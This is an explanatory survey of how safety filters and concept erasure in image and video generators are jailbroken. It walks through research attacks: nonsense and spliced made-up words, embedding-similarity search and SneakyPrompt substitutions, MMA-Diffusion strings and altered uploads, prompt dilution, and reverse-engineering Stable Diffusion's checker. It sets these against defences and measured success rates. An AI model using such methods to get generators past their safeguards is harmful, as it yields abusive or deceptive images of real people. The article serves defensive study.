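# Jailbreaking safety filters and concept erasure in text-to-image and video generators

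## How image and video generators work and where their safeguards sit

Image and video generators are programs that turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture or a video clip. Well-known image generators include Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, and the one in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Most people use generators for illustration, advertising or fun, but some use them to make sexual pictures of real people, gore or political fakes. Companies that offer generators try to prevent this by filtering prompts and inspecting finished images. Researchers have also developed concept erasure, which alters a model so that it no longer produces a chosen subject. A jailbreak is an input or procedure that makes a generator produce what its safeguards should prevent. Since 2022, researchers and ordinary users have found jailbreaks for every kind of safeguard, and defenders have responded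 with new safeguards.

In September, OpenAI reported more than 3 billion images a week in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). By November, the company's count had reached 4 billion, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). At that volume, a safeguard that failed on one image in a million would let through 4,000 a week.

### From noise to picture

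Much of the research on jailbreaks concerns diffusion models. A diffusion model is a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image or video remains. Training runs the other way. The developers take a picture, mix in a known amount of random noise, and have a neural network estimate the noise. They then adjust the network to shrink the squared error:

loss = average of ‖ε − e(x_t, t)‖²

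Here ε is the noise the developers added, x_t is the picture at noise level t, and e(x_t, t) is the network's estimate of ε. A network that estimates the noise well at every level can also generate pictures. The program starts with pure noise, subtracts part of the noise the network predicts, and repeats the process on the slightly cleaner result.

Repeating the denoising step takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) report that generation usually takes 25 to 1,000 steps, each a full run of the network. They reduced the computation by denoising a compressed version of the picture. They first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers and a decoder that restores it. The space of these grids is called the latent space. In their text-to-image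 model, each side shrinks by a factor of 8, so a 256 by 256 pixel picture becomes a 32 by 32 grid, with 64 times fewer positions. All the denoising happens on the grid, and the decoder turns the final grid into pixels in a single pass. Rombach and colleagues also put the trained weights online, and Stable Diffusion was developed from this work.

A generator's text encoder turns the prompt into the numbers that steer the image. It first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then computes an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. At every denoising step, a mechanism called cross-attention compares each region of the latent grid with each token's embedding and feeds in more from the tokens that fit that region best. The denoising network receives the prompt only as embeddings, so any text whose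 embeddings resemble those of "dog" will tend to steer it towards a dog.

The usual measure of resemblance between two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by their lengths as vectors, so only their direction affects the result. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24 / 25 = 0.96. Two lists that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same.

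CLIP is a model that places images and texts in one space so that matching pairs lie close together, which makes it possible to compare pictures with text. Many generators use CLIP's text half as their text encoder, and many safeguards also use CLIP to compare a finished picture with a stored list of forbidden concepts. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on attacking such safeguards, describes this design as one of the standard ones.

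### Classifier-free guidance

A diffusion model that merely receives the prompt often follows it loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a cheap way to make it follow more closely. Earlier work had used a separate image classifier to push each step towards the right subject, which meant training a second network on noisy pictures. Ho and Salimans trained one network and, at random, left out the condition (in their experiments a class label, in a text-to-image model the caption). The same network can then predict noise with a prompt or without one, and at each step the program combines the two predictions:

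guided prediction = e(none) + s[e(prompt) − e(none)]

The number s is the guidance scale. Suppose that at one position of the grid the network predicts 0.20 without a prompt and 0.30 with the prompt "a dog on a beach". The prompt has moved the prediction by 0.10. With s = 1 the guided prediction is simply 0.30. With s = 1.5 it is 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.35, and with s = 10, the setting behind the sample pictures that Rombach and colleagues printed, it is 1.20. The formula exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes. (Ho and Salimans themselves write (1 + w)e(prompt) − w·e(none), which is the same thing with s = 1 + w.)

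Guidance makes pictures sharper and more faithful to the condition, but less varied. On a standard set of captions, Rombach and colleagues used a guidance scale of only 1.5 to improve their model's FID from 23.31 to 12.63. FID is a statistical distance between generated and real pictures, so lower is better. Defenders can also use the guidance formula. If the operator replaces e(none) with a prediction for "dog", every step moves the picture away from dogs, and some concept erasure methods start from this subtraction.

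Diffusion video generators denoise many frames together so that objects stay consistent from one frame to the next. Their operators have to check moving pictures and often sound as well. In native image generation, the conversational model makes the image itself, or works closely with a built-in generator, and uses the conversation as context. OpenAI moved ChatGPT to this design in March 2025, and its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) contrasts it with the company's older, separate DALL·E 3 models. A native generator need not be a diffusion model, and companies do not always disclose which kind they run.

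### Five places for a safeguard

A ban on pictures of dogs is a harmless example that raises the same technical problems as bans on nudity or gore. An operator can enforce the ban in five places.

- Training data. The operator removes dog pictures before training, so that the model has little from which to learn what a dog looks like. This has to happen early, since cleaning the data does nothing for a model that someone has already trained.
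- The prompt filter, a safeguard that reads the request and blocks or rewrites it before the generator runs. The crudest version rejects any prompt with the word "dog" in it. Others compare the prompt's embedding with that of "dog", or give the prompt to a language model along with the operator's policy.
- The model's weights. Through concept erasure the operator changes the trained network so that a request for a dog yields something else.
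- The image checker, which inspects the finished picture or video and withholds it if it finds a dog.
- Monitoring of accounts. The operator looks for users who ask for dogs again and again, and suspends them.

OpenAI describes four of the five in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026. The company filters its training data. A language model checks each request against policy before it reaches the image generator, and a second model, which interprets text and images together, checks the prompt and any uploaded image, then the output. OpenAI uses automated and human review to look for patterns of misuse, and it mentions suspending accounts only when discussing biological risks. It does not list concept erasure. Video involves more checks. OpenAI wrote in its system card for *Sora 2*, a video generator, that it screened prompts, output frames, audio transcripts and text descriptions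 of the scene.

Prompt filters are the most common first barrier because they need little computation. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) points out that a blocked request never reaches the generator, which needs much more. Some filters also rewrite prompts. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) describes how DALL·E 3 uses a language model that expands each prompt into a fuller description and can decline to do so. Since language models choose words partly at random, the same prompt may pass on one try and fail on the next.

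### One request through the pipeline

Li and colleagues write the hosted pipeline as a rule with three branches. Let x be the prompt, F the prompt filter, G the generator and H the image checker, with a value of 1 when a safeguard objects. The service's response T(x) is then:

- blocked, if F(x) = 1;
- blocked, if F(x) = 0 and H(G(x)) = 1;
- the image G(x), if F(x) = 0 and H(G(x)) = 0.

Suppose a user of the dog-free service asks for "a family picnic in a park". The prompt filter finds no dog in the text, so F(x) = 0. The text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, the generator starts from random noise, and after dozens of guided steps the decoder produces a picture of the picnic. Photographs of picnics often include a dog, and so does this picture. The image checker compares the picture with the concept "dog" and finds a similarity above its threshold, so H(G(x)) = 1 and the user gets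 an error message. If the user had typed "a dog on a beach", the prompt filter would have rejected the request before the generator ran.

The user in this story did nothing wrong, and no prompt filter could have caught the dog, because it appeared only during generation. The rule also doesn't show every safeguard. Cleaned training data and edited weights act inside G, where they change which pictures can arise. Account monitoring is left out because it works across many requests, and the rule describes only one. Real services are also more complicated than the rule. Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, draw a similar pipeline with two successive prompt checks and call it a conceptual abstraction, since companies do not publish their exact designs. Villa and colleagues had to infer the order of DALL·E's filters from how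 long the service took to respond.

### Three cases that are easy to confuse

News reports and research papers use "jailbreak" for very different events, and the differences matter when deciding who failed and what would help.

In the strict sense, a jailbreak gets around an existing safeguard against a picture. For example, a user of a service that bans pictures of dogs words a prompt so that it passes the filter, the generator still draws a dog, and the image checker fails to catch it. The operator can respond by improving the filter or the checker.

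In other cases, no safeguard covers the request. The operator may have banned photographs of dogs without thinking of cartoons, or may have no rule about dogs at all, so a user who plainly asks for a cartoon dog gets one. Such cases may involve serious misuse, but they do not show how well safeguards resist attack. The fix is to write the missing rule and enforce it.

When someone downloads a checkpoint (a saved set of model weights) and runs it on their own computer, no company can filter their prompts or suspend their account, so better filters on hosted services don't help. If the checkpoint comes with a separate program that checks images, the user can switch it off. The only safeguards left are those the developers built into the training data and the weights, and the user can retrain the weights.

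Studies often mix these settings. Mustafa and colleagues tested hosted products such as Google's Gemini alongside Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model, and note that such open models have minimal external safeguards. A forbidden picture from a hosted product means that its deployed filters failed, while one from the open model may mean only that the checkers the researchers added for the test were weak.

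### What the attacker can see, and how researchers count

An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and use them to compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. The attacker can then work out which change to a prompt brings the picture closer to the target. An attacker with black-box access sees only the system's responses. *DiSCO* (2026), a paper on defending generators, sorts the known attacks into these two groups.

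Black-box access varies considerably in practice. Villa and colleagues assume an attacker who can send unlimited requests to DALL·E and see the images and, with DALL·E 3, the rewritten prompt. *Mirage* assumes an attacker who can learn only whether the checker accepted or rejected an image. Li and colleagues construct their prompts without querying the target, using publicly available models as stand-ins. Black-box testing can also be done on locally run models. For *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026), researchers ran ten generators on their own machines and deliberately ignored the weights.

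An adversarial prompt is written or computed to pass the safeguards and still produce the forbidden image. Two rates measure how well such prompts work. The bypass rate is the share of adversarial prompts that pass the safeguards, whatever image results. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that pass the safeguards and also produce the forbidden content. ASR-1 allows one image per prompt, while ASR-4 allows four and counts the prompt as a success if any of them shows the forbidden content.

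The bypass rate can be much higher than the share of prompts that produce images judged unsafe, and that share depends on the judge and the number of images generated per prompt. Li and colleagues sent prompts from an older attack, MMA-Diffusion, to GPT-image-2, a commercial OpenAI model, and the bypass rate was 100%. With one image per prompt, the automatic judge MHSC found no unsafe images, while another, Q16, found them for 13.33% of prompts. With four images per prompt, the figures rose to 13.33% for MHSC and 33.33% for Q16. The sample was small (the percentages are consistent with 45 prompts).

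OpenAI's own test of Images 2.5 comes closest to an ASR-1. For the version called Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts that OpenAI designed to provoke violations led to a harmless picture, 21.9% to a block and 1.09% to a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. The prompts came from a fixed list, so an attacker who rewrites a prompt after every refusal could succeed considerably more often.

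## Made-up words and optimised strings, 2022 to 2024

When users asked DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, for a picture with writing in it, the writing usually came out as gibberish. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, used some of this gibberish as prompts and found that certain strings each produced pictures of one particular thing. A filter that looks for forbidden words does not catch such strings. Over the next two years, other researchers wrote programs that search for them, so attackers no longer had to find them by chance.

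### Birds, bugs and DALL-E 2

Daras and Dimakis had only black-box access. In their main example, they asked for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, then submitted the text that appeared in the picture as new prompts. One word produced vegetables. The phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds, and a longer phrase from a repeat of the experiment produced bugs. When they joined the two phrases with the word "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs.

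Daras and Dimakis reported that these results were fragile. The bugs phrase produced bugs or pests in about half of the images, and mostly other animals in the rest. The bird phrase was much more consistent, although it sometimes produced flying insects when they varied the style. Other gibberish produced random images, and they had to experiment a lot to find strings that worked.

They conjectured that the strings are adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, meaning inputs that cause errors a person would not make. If so, the embedding of the bird phrase lies close to the embedding of "bird", and the generator receives only the embedding. They did not measure the distance. They also noted the safety risk that gibberish might get past filters that check the prompt's text.

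Other researchers quickly objected. Benjamin Hilton added "3D render" to the bugs phrase and got sea creatures and rocks, according to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand*. His best guess was random chance, or perhaps that the bird phrase looked like a species' Latin name. AI researcher Joscha Bach agreed that the bird phrase was no hoax, but Bach (2022) called its connection to the text in the pictures spurious, because DALL-E 2 drew different "secret words" every time. As a control, AI Weirdness' *Reading tea leaves* tested a garbled string from an old, unrelated program for naming paint colours, and DALL-E 2 produced a crisp, identifiable set of images from that too.

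These objections seriously weaken the idea of a secret language, but they matter much less to the security worry. That worry requires only that a meaningless string can consistently steer the generator to the same subject, and the paint-colour test is further evidence that it can. However, Daras and Dimakis had no way to choose the subject, so someone who wanted a picture of a dog might find only a string that produced snails.

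### Why a generator can process words that no dictionary contains

A text encoder processes a prompt as tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. The tokenizer, which splits the prompt into tokens, usually builds its vocabulary by byte pair encoding. This method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair of pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare or invented words stay in several pieces. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, according to *Jailbreaking Prompt Attack* (2024), a paper on computing adversarial prompts.

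A tokenizer that has no token for the invented word "dogmobile" might split it into "dog" and "mobile". Both pieces appear often in the encoder's training data, and the encoder will compute an embedding from them that probably carries some of the meaning of "dog". A filter that compares whole words with a list containing "dog" finds no match.

Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, suggested that the bird phrase worked at least partly because it shares its opening tokens with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two families of birds. He then used the same idea to make up words for subjects he had chosen in advance, a method he called macaronic prompting. He spliced together fragments of the words for a subject in several European languages (for birds, Vögel, uccelli, oiseaux and pájaros). Training captions from the web come in many languages,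 so the model links the fragments to the same subject. DALL-E 2 drew birds, and the method also worked for butterflies, rabbits, cliffs and firefighters.

Millière's second method, evocative prompting, uses invented words that only resemble real ones. Pseudo-Latin species names produced images of organisms, and the made-up place name "Valtorigiano" produced images of an old Italian town. Millière considered this method the smaller threat because it gives an attacker far less control.

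But tokenisation can't be the whole explanation. Millière found that splices worked just as well when he cut the source words at arbitrary points instead of token boundaries, and his evocative words need not contain a meaningful piece of any real word. Several spliced words also worked on DALL-E mini, a separate model with a different tokeniser. Others failed there. One word meant to produce butterflies produced mushrooms, and one meant to produce birds produced houses, perhaps because both the word and the houses looked French. Encoders also seem to learn which spellings go with which kinds of thing, with small differences between models. Millière tested harmless subjects and printed sample pictures without counting success rates, so his paper shows that the technique can work but not how often.

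Ordinary words can also steer a generator towards something the prompt never names. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, asked DALL-E 2 for a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site. The pictures showed both the bird called a crane and a construction crane, although the prompt did not contain the word "crane".

### From lucky finds to search

An attacker who can compute embeddings can search for a substitute prompt automatically, without luck or a knowledge of languages. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) demonstrated this on Midjourney, a commercial image generator that had banned a word because of a copyright issue with a famous photograph. A program searched for a different prompt with similar features, and Midjourney reproduced the photograph from it. Adding more words to the ban did not stop the search, which found another prompt.

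In general form, let x be the prompt that the filter blocks, E the text encoder and F the prompt filter, with F = 1 when it objects. The attacker looks for a new prompt x′ that solves:

maximise cos(E(x′), E(x)), subject to F(x′) = 0

Suppose x is "a dog on a beach" and a program tries three candidates. The first scores 0.97 but contains the word "dog", so the filter rejects it. The second and third pass, with scores of 0.90 and 0.40. The program keeps the second and looks for small changes that raise its score. This works because the filter only checks for listed words, which leaves many prompts whose embeddings are close to that of x. Few candidates would both pass and score highly if the filter instead used the generator's own encoder and rejected every prompt with an embedding near x's.

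The two conditions still conflict. *Jailbreaking Prompt Attack* reports that an unconstrained search tends to choose highly sensitive words, since their embeddings lie closest to the forbidden concept. The method therefore has to exclude those words explicitly.

### SneakyPrompt

Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) built *SneakyPrompt*, which they describe as the first automated attack on these safety filters. They assumed that the attacker has black-box access to the target and can make only a limited number of queries, because services charge for each image. The attacker also needs a text encoder on their own computer. For Stable Diffusion, this can be the generator's own encoder, which is public. For DALL-E 2, they used a public CLIP encoder instead.

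The program replaces only the words that trigger the filter and sends the new prompt to the service. If the service blocks it, the program tries other replacements. If the service returns an image, the program measures the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the original prompt's embedding, and continues until the similarity reaches a threshold. A small network trained by reinforcement learning chooses the replacements. It is rewarded for passing the filter and for staying close to the original meaning, so its choices improve and it needs fewer queries than a random search.

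The program judges the finished image, so it works the same way whether a prompt filter or an image checker blocked an attempt. Yang, Hui and colleagues illustrated this with a filter against cats and dogs attached to DALL-E 2. In the dog examples, the program had replaced only the word "dog", and the surrounding sentence still described a wet nose or a growl at a stranger. Those descriptions may therefore account for much of the effect that seems to come from the odd replacement words.

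The SneakyPrompt paper reports that its method got sexual or violent images out of DALL-E 2, where earlier manual methods and general-purpose attacks on text classifiers had failed. It also distinguishes one-time attacks, in which the attacker runs a new search for each image, from re-use attacks, in which people share finished prompts. Re-use requires no new search, but a generator starts from different random noise each time, so a prompt that worked once may not work again. The researchers told OpenAI and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, about the flaw. OpenAI did not respond, while Stability AI was interested in developing stronger filters with them.

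In November 2023, PetaPixel reported in *Researchers Say NSFW AI Images Can be Generated by Nonsense Prompts* that it had tried two of the published nonsense words in DALL-E and got no prohibited images. OpenAI may have changed its filters or its model by then, or the words' success may have depended on chance. Either way, a published string is much weaker evidence about a hosted product than a search that anyone can rerun.

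### MMA-Diffusion

*MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the whole prompt, whereas SneakyPrompt swaps words. It also attacks image checkers by altering an uploaded picture. The text attack needs white-box access to one model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, but no feedback from the final target during the search. It starts from random tokens and uses gradients to estimate which replacements would bring the string's embedding closer to that of the forbidden prompt. It keeps the best candidate and repeats, never selecting a token on a list of sensitive words. The result is a jumble of word fragments and punctuation.

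Yang, Gao and colleagues computed such strings for 1,000 captions with adult content and averaged the verdicts of three automatic judges. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attack success rate was 83.37% with four images per prompt and 67.54% with one. The same strings, unchanged, reached 73.70% and 44.84% on SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. The researchers attribute the transfer to text encoders that learned similar representations from similar data. They used a simple prompt filter that they had set up themselves, and the attack avoids listed words by design. The figures are therefore better evidence of how well the strings preserve meaning than of how hard a company's filter is to pass.

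The tests on Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai, another commercial service, used real filters of unknown design. For each of 30 forbidden prompts, the researchers sent ten adversarial strings and counted a success if at least one produced a faithful image. By that measure, they succeeded for 83.33% of the prompts on Midjourney and 90% on Leonardo.Ai. Their results for individual strings look very different:

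| Theme | Midjourney: bypass rate | Midjourney: ASR-4 | Leonardo.Ai: bypass rate | Leonardo.Ai: ASR-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 22% | 3.96% | 64% | 38% |
| Gore | 55.33% | 27.67% | 100% | 86.67% |
| Horror | 70% | 41.11% | 100% | 85.56% |
| Racism | 63.33% | 10% | 100% | 73.33% |
| Politics | 66% | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Public figures | 100% | 48.57% | 100% | 58% |

The 3.96% for adult content on Midjourney amounts to about two strings out of 50. Allowing ten tries greatly raises the chance of success. If each string had a 20% chance and the tries were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time. The headline figure is fair for a patient attacker, but it mixes themes that Midjourney policed with others that it barely policed. Midjourney had no defence against images of public figures, so those cases reflect the lack of a rule more than a failure of the filter.

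Every string about public figures passed both services' filters, but only about half produced the intended picture. The search had excluded the public figures' names, and without a name the generator often drew someone associated with the target. For example, strings aimed at Joe Biden often produced pictures of Barack Obama.

### What weakened these attacks

Strings like MMA-Diffusion's are easy to recognise as unnatural. *Mirage* notes that the text attack produces text with high perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a passage. For a text of n tokens, where p_i is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the earlier ones:

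perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p_i)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, and less likely tokens raise it. An operator can reject prompts above some threshold without knowing what they would produce. Millière had considered a stricter rule, which would reject any word missing from a large multilingual dictionary, but warned that it would also block proper names and typing errors. A perplexity threshold probably has the same problem to a lesser degree. Researchers also built defences with these strings in mind. *DiffGuard* (2024) tested its text-based safety checker on MMA-Diffusion's prompts.

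Changes in the generators probably mattered too. A string computed on CLIP works on another generator only if that generator's encoder gives it a similar embedding. In 2022, The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 develops a hidden vocabulary* already contrasted DALL-E 2's reliance on CLIP with Google's Imagen, which used a large language model to process the prompt. Native image generators, and systems in which a language model first rewrites the request, process the string even more differently. OpenAI's main service also no longer uses DALL-E 2, the model behind the most famous results. However, strings that work on Stable Diffusion 1.5 will keep working on any saved copy of it.

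The 2026 test by Li and colleagues is consistent with this. The MMA-Diffusion prompts passed GPT-image-2's filter, but the generator mostly did not produce the forbidden images. However, Li and colleagues reused old strings, and a new SneakyPrompt-style search using feedback from GPT-image-2 could find strings that work better.

Attackers now have less reason to run such a search. Mustafa and colleagues report attack success rates of up to 74.47% using only readable prompts, with no optimisation and no access to any model's weights. A perplexity detector is also unlikely to flag a fluent sentence.

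## Checkers that inspect the finished image, 2022 to 2026

An image checker does not depend on how a prompt is worded. If gibberish makes the generator draw a dog, the checker still receives a picture of a dog. The best-known early example was released publicly with Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The developers published the checker's code without explaining it and stored the forbidden concepts only as embeddings, so nobody could read what it was supposed to block. That October, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the design in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*.

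### The Stable Diffusion checker

The checker runs the finished picture through CLIP's image encoder, which returns an embedding of 768 numbers. It compares this embedding I with 17 stored embeddings C₁ to C₁₇, each computed from a word or short phrase, and blacks out the picture if

cos(I, C_i) > T_i for any i from 1 to 17

Each concept has its own threshold T_i, between 0.18 and 0.22. The thresholds are this low because CLIP rarely gives a picture and a text a similarity near 1, even when they match. There are also three "special care" concepts, all descriptions of children. If the picture is close to one of these, all 17 thresholds drop by 0.01, which makes the check stricter.

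It's hard to turn an embedding back into words directly, but anyone can embed a guess and compare the two embeddings. Rando and colleagues tried 10,000 common English words and several lists of profanities, body parts and forum names, the way attackers recover weak passwords. A similarity of 1 meant they had found a concept. The search took about a minute on a graphics processor that rents for less than a dollar. It recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found close matches for the other two.

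All 17 concepts were about nudity or sex, which explained why the checker had let every violent picture through. Hiding the list made this gap more dangerous, because a developer who built an app on Stable Diffusion could easily assume the checker covered gore. The Stable Diffusion team told the researchers it had hidden the words to spare users explicit content. Secrecy offered little protection, because people who ran the model on their own computers could switch the checker off.

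The checker also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15, though none were explicit. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump near one of the forbidden concepts, an association no one would have intended.

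### Dilution

Rando and colleagues found that adding harmless detail to a prompt, which they call prompt dilution, could get sexual content past the checker. One such prompt succeeded about half the time. The technique works because the checker computes a single embedding for the whole image, and a forbidden object in a busy scene has little effect on that embedding.

A simplified model with two dimensions shows the effect. Let one axis stand for "dog" and the other for everything else, and suppose that dogs fill a share a of the picture. The picture's embedding is (a, 1 − a), the embedding of "dog" is (1, 0), and their similarity is

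cos = a / √(a² + (1 − a)²)

A close-up with a = 0.9 scores 0.99. A street scene with a = 0.3 scores 0.39, although the dog in it may be clear. With a threshold of 0.5, the checker blocks the close-up and passes the street scene, along with every other picture in which dogs fill less than about 37% of the frame. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would catch the street scene, but a real picture of a wolf or a fluffy rug might also score above 0.35, so the operator would get more false alarms.

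Rando and colleagues suggested splitting the picture into parts and checking each one. A part that shows mostly a dog would again score close to 1. But each additional part gives the checker another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless parts and its errors are independent, it will block 8.6% of harmless pictures split into nine parts.

### Classifiers trained on labelled pictures

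Other checkers learn the boundary from examples. Three are common in research, where they are also used to judge whether an attack worked. NudeNet was trained on about 160,000 labelled pictures and detects particular body parts in particular places, which should make it less sensitive to dilution. Q16 compares each picture's CLIP embedding with two embeddings optimised on rated photographs, one for morally acceptable content and one for unacceptable content. It covers violence and many other subjects, but not sex. *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the third, which other papers call MHSC. It consists of small classifiers on top of CLIP for sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political images, trained on generated pictures.

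Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared these classifiers in *UnsafeBench*, using 10,146 pictures that they had labelled by hand. Some were real-world images from the web, and others came from a gallery of AI-generated pictures. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged pictures that break the rules) and recall R (the share of rule-breaking pictures that the classifier flags):

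F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The Stable Diffusion checker had an F1 score of 0.73 on AI-generated sexual images. A checker would get this score if it caught 80 of 100 sexual images (a recall of 0.80) and wrongly flagged 40 other images (a precision of 0.67). The table gives F1 scores for three categories, with a dash where a classifier does not cover the category.

| Classifier | Sexual, real | Sexual, AI | Violence, real | Violence, AI | Hate, real | Hate, AI |
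|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | – | – | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – | – | – |
| Q16 | – | – | 0.693 | 0.612 | 0.641 | 0.336 |
| MHSC | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.247 | 0.533 | 0.320 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.712 | 0.556 | 0.254 |

The much-criticised Stable Diffusion checker did better than NudeNet at the one job it was built for. In these categories, NudeNet and Q16, which were trained on real photographs, did worse on AI-generated pictures than on real ones, while MHSC usually did better on the AI-generated ones. Training data therefore seems to matter a great deal, and an operator who attaches a checker built for web photographs to a generator should expect it to miss more.

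Qu and colleagues traced part of the drop to two features of AI-generated pictures, artistic styles and grids of several small images. They tested this on 17 real pictures that the classifiers had judged correctly, either giving them an increasingly strong oil-painting look or arranging them in grids of up to 16. Accuracy generally fell as the style grew stronger and the grids grew larger. The sample is small, but the result is relevant to operators of image generators, who will have to check many images in painted styles.

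The scores also depend on the labels, and the annotators agreed only moderately about what was unsafe (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the classifiers' apparent errors may be reasonable readings of a vague rule, such as a ban on "shocking" images.

### Guards that read a written policy

GPT-4V, in the last row of the table, is OpenAI's general-purpose vision-language model from 2023, which takes an image and text and answers in text. It had the best overall F1 in *UnsafeBench*, 0.709, without any training for the task. Its F1 was 0.61 when the instruction only asked it to classify the image as safe or unsafe, and 0.68 and 0.71 with instructions that defined the category.

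Checking 1,000 pictures took about 50 minutes and cost $20. OpenAI's service now produces 4 billion images a week, and checking them all at that price would cost $80 million a week. Smaller models trained as guards are much cheaper. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) built two for *LlavaGuard*. The smaller has 0.5 billion parameters and takes 0.075 seconds per picture on one data-centre graphics processor. About 500 of these processors, running constantly, could check 4 billion images a week. Google and Meta have also released vision-language guards, ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 4.

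LlavaGuard takes the operator's policy along with the image and returns a verdict, a category and a short explanation. The default policy has nine categories, and an operator can change what each one permits. For example, the dog-free service could allow working guide dogs, an exception that would be very hard to express as a similarity threshold.

Helff and colleagues altered some of the training data to make the model follow such changes. They took pictures labelled unsafe, rewrote the policy to permit that category and switched the label to safe. The same picture then had a different correct answer under each policy, so the model could not rely on memorising what unsafe pictures look like. The general-purpose model they started from could describe a picture well, but the policy had little effect on its answers.

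Helff and colleagues report that LlavaGuard was more accurate than other guards, including OpenAI's moderation model and Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta designed for chatbot conversations. They built their dataset from an existing photograph collection and from pictures found through web searches, and its test portion has 824 examples. Given the *UnsafeBench* results, LlavaGuard could be less accurate on images from a new generator.

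Symbols are harder for every kind of guard to classify. GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless pictures in the hate category and missed 14.4% of the hateful ones. The misses included Nazi symbols in tattoos, which take up little space and can't be identified as hateful without knowing what they mean.

### Altering an uploaded picture

A classifier that works well on ordinary pictures can fail on one altered to fool it. Qu and colleagues used the classifiers' gradients to find pixel changes of at most 1% of the brightness range. Under the strongest of these attacks, the five older classifiers still judged at most 0.3% of the pictures correctly, while LLaVA, an open vision-language model, got 71% of real and 59% of AI-generated pictures right. Random noise of the same size barely affected the older classifiers, so they fail because the attacker chooses the changes carefully.

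A user of a hosted service cannot normally do this, since the checker inspects the picture before the user receives it. But many services let users upload a picture and have the generator change part of it, which gives an attacker some influence over the finished image. In the image attack from *MMA-Diffusion*, by Yang and colleagues, the attacker alters the uploaded picture too slightly for anyone to notice, but the alteration still affects the output. The attacker chooses it to lower whichever of the checker's similarity scores exceed their thresholds, while the output still shows the forbidden content.

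Yang and colleagues tested 60 altered pictures of people who did not exist. They had white-box access to Stable Diffusion and its checker, and human judges looked at the results. With four outputs per picture, the attack success rate was 88.52%. Against two other checkers, MHSC and Q16, the success rate for the same pictures fell to 30.91% and 20%, and some of the pictures that passed might have done so without alteration. An attack computed on one checker therefore transferred poorly to checkers with a different design, at least in 2024.

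Later attacks need less access or less work. *Universally Unfiltered and Unseen* (2025) presents an attack that does not have to be recomputed for every input. The paper reports about four times MMA-Diffusion's success rate on Runway's inpainting model, which fills in selected parts of a picture, with both a prompt filter and a checker in place. The attack in *Mirage* needs no access to the checker's weights. It uses a public CLIP model as a stand-in and moves the uploaded picture's embedding towards the target and away from concepts that checkers commonly forbid. It then refines the result using a limited number of accept-or-reject answers from the real checker. Matching the target conflicts with evading the checker, since a more faithful forbidden image is easier to detect, but the paper reports high success rates against three checkers of different designs, including NudeNet.

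### When two layers fail together

Operators combine safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose that the dog-free service receives 1,000 adversarial prompts, each of which would produce a dog. The prompt filter misses 20% of them, so 200 reach the generator. The checker misses 10% of dog pictures. If its errors are unrelated to the filter's, it misses 20 of the 200, and 2% of the prompts succeed. The general rule is:

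P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(checker misses, given that the filter missed)

The 2% figure uses the checker's overall miss rate for the last term, which is correct only if the filter's and the checker's errors are independent. The checker would miss 100 of the 1,000 pictures if it saw them all. If all 100 come from prompts that also fool the filter, then 100 dogs get through, or 10%. The checker alone would have missed the same 100, so the filter adds no protection in that case.

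A filter and a checker will probably share some failures, because both may use CLIP, with its blind spots, and both may enforce the same incomplete list of concepts. Even very different models can fail on the same cases. In *UnsafeBench*, 58 hateful pictures got past both Q16 and GPT-4V. But MMA-Diffusion's altered pictures transferred poorly, which suggests that a second checker of a different design would stop many attacks aimed at the first.

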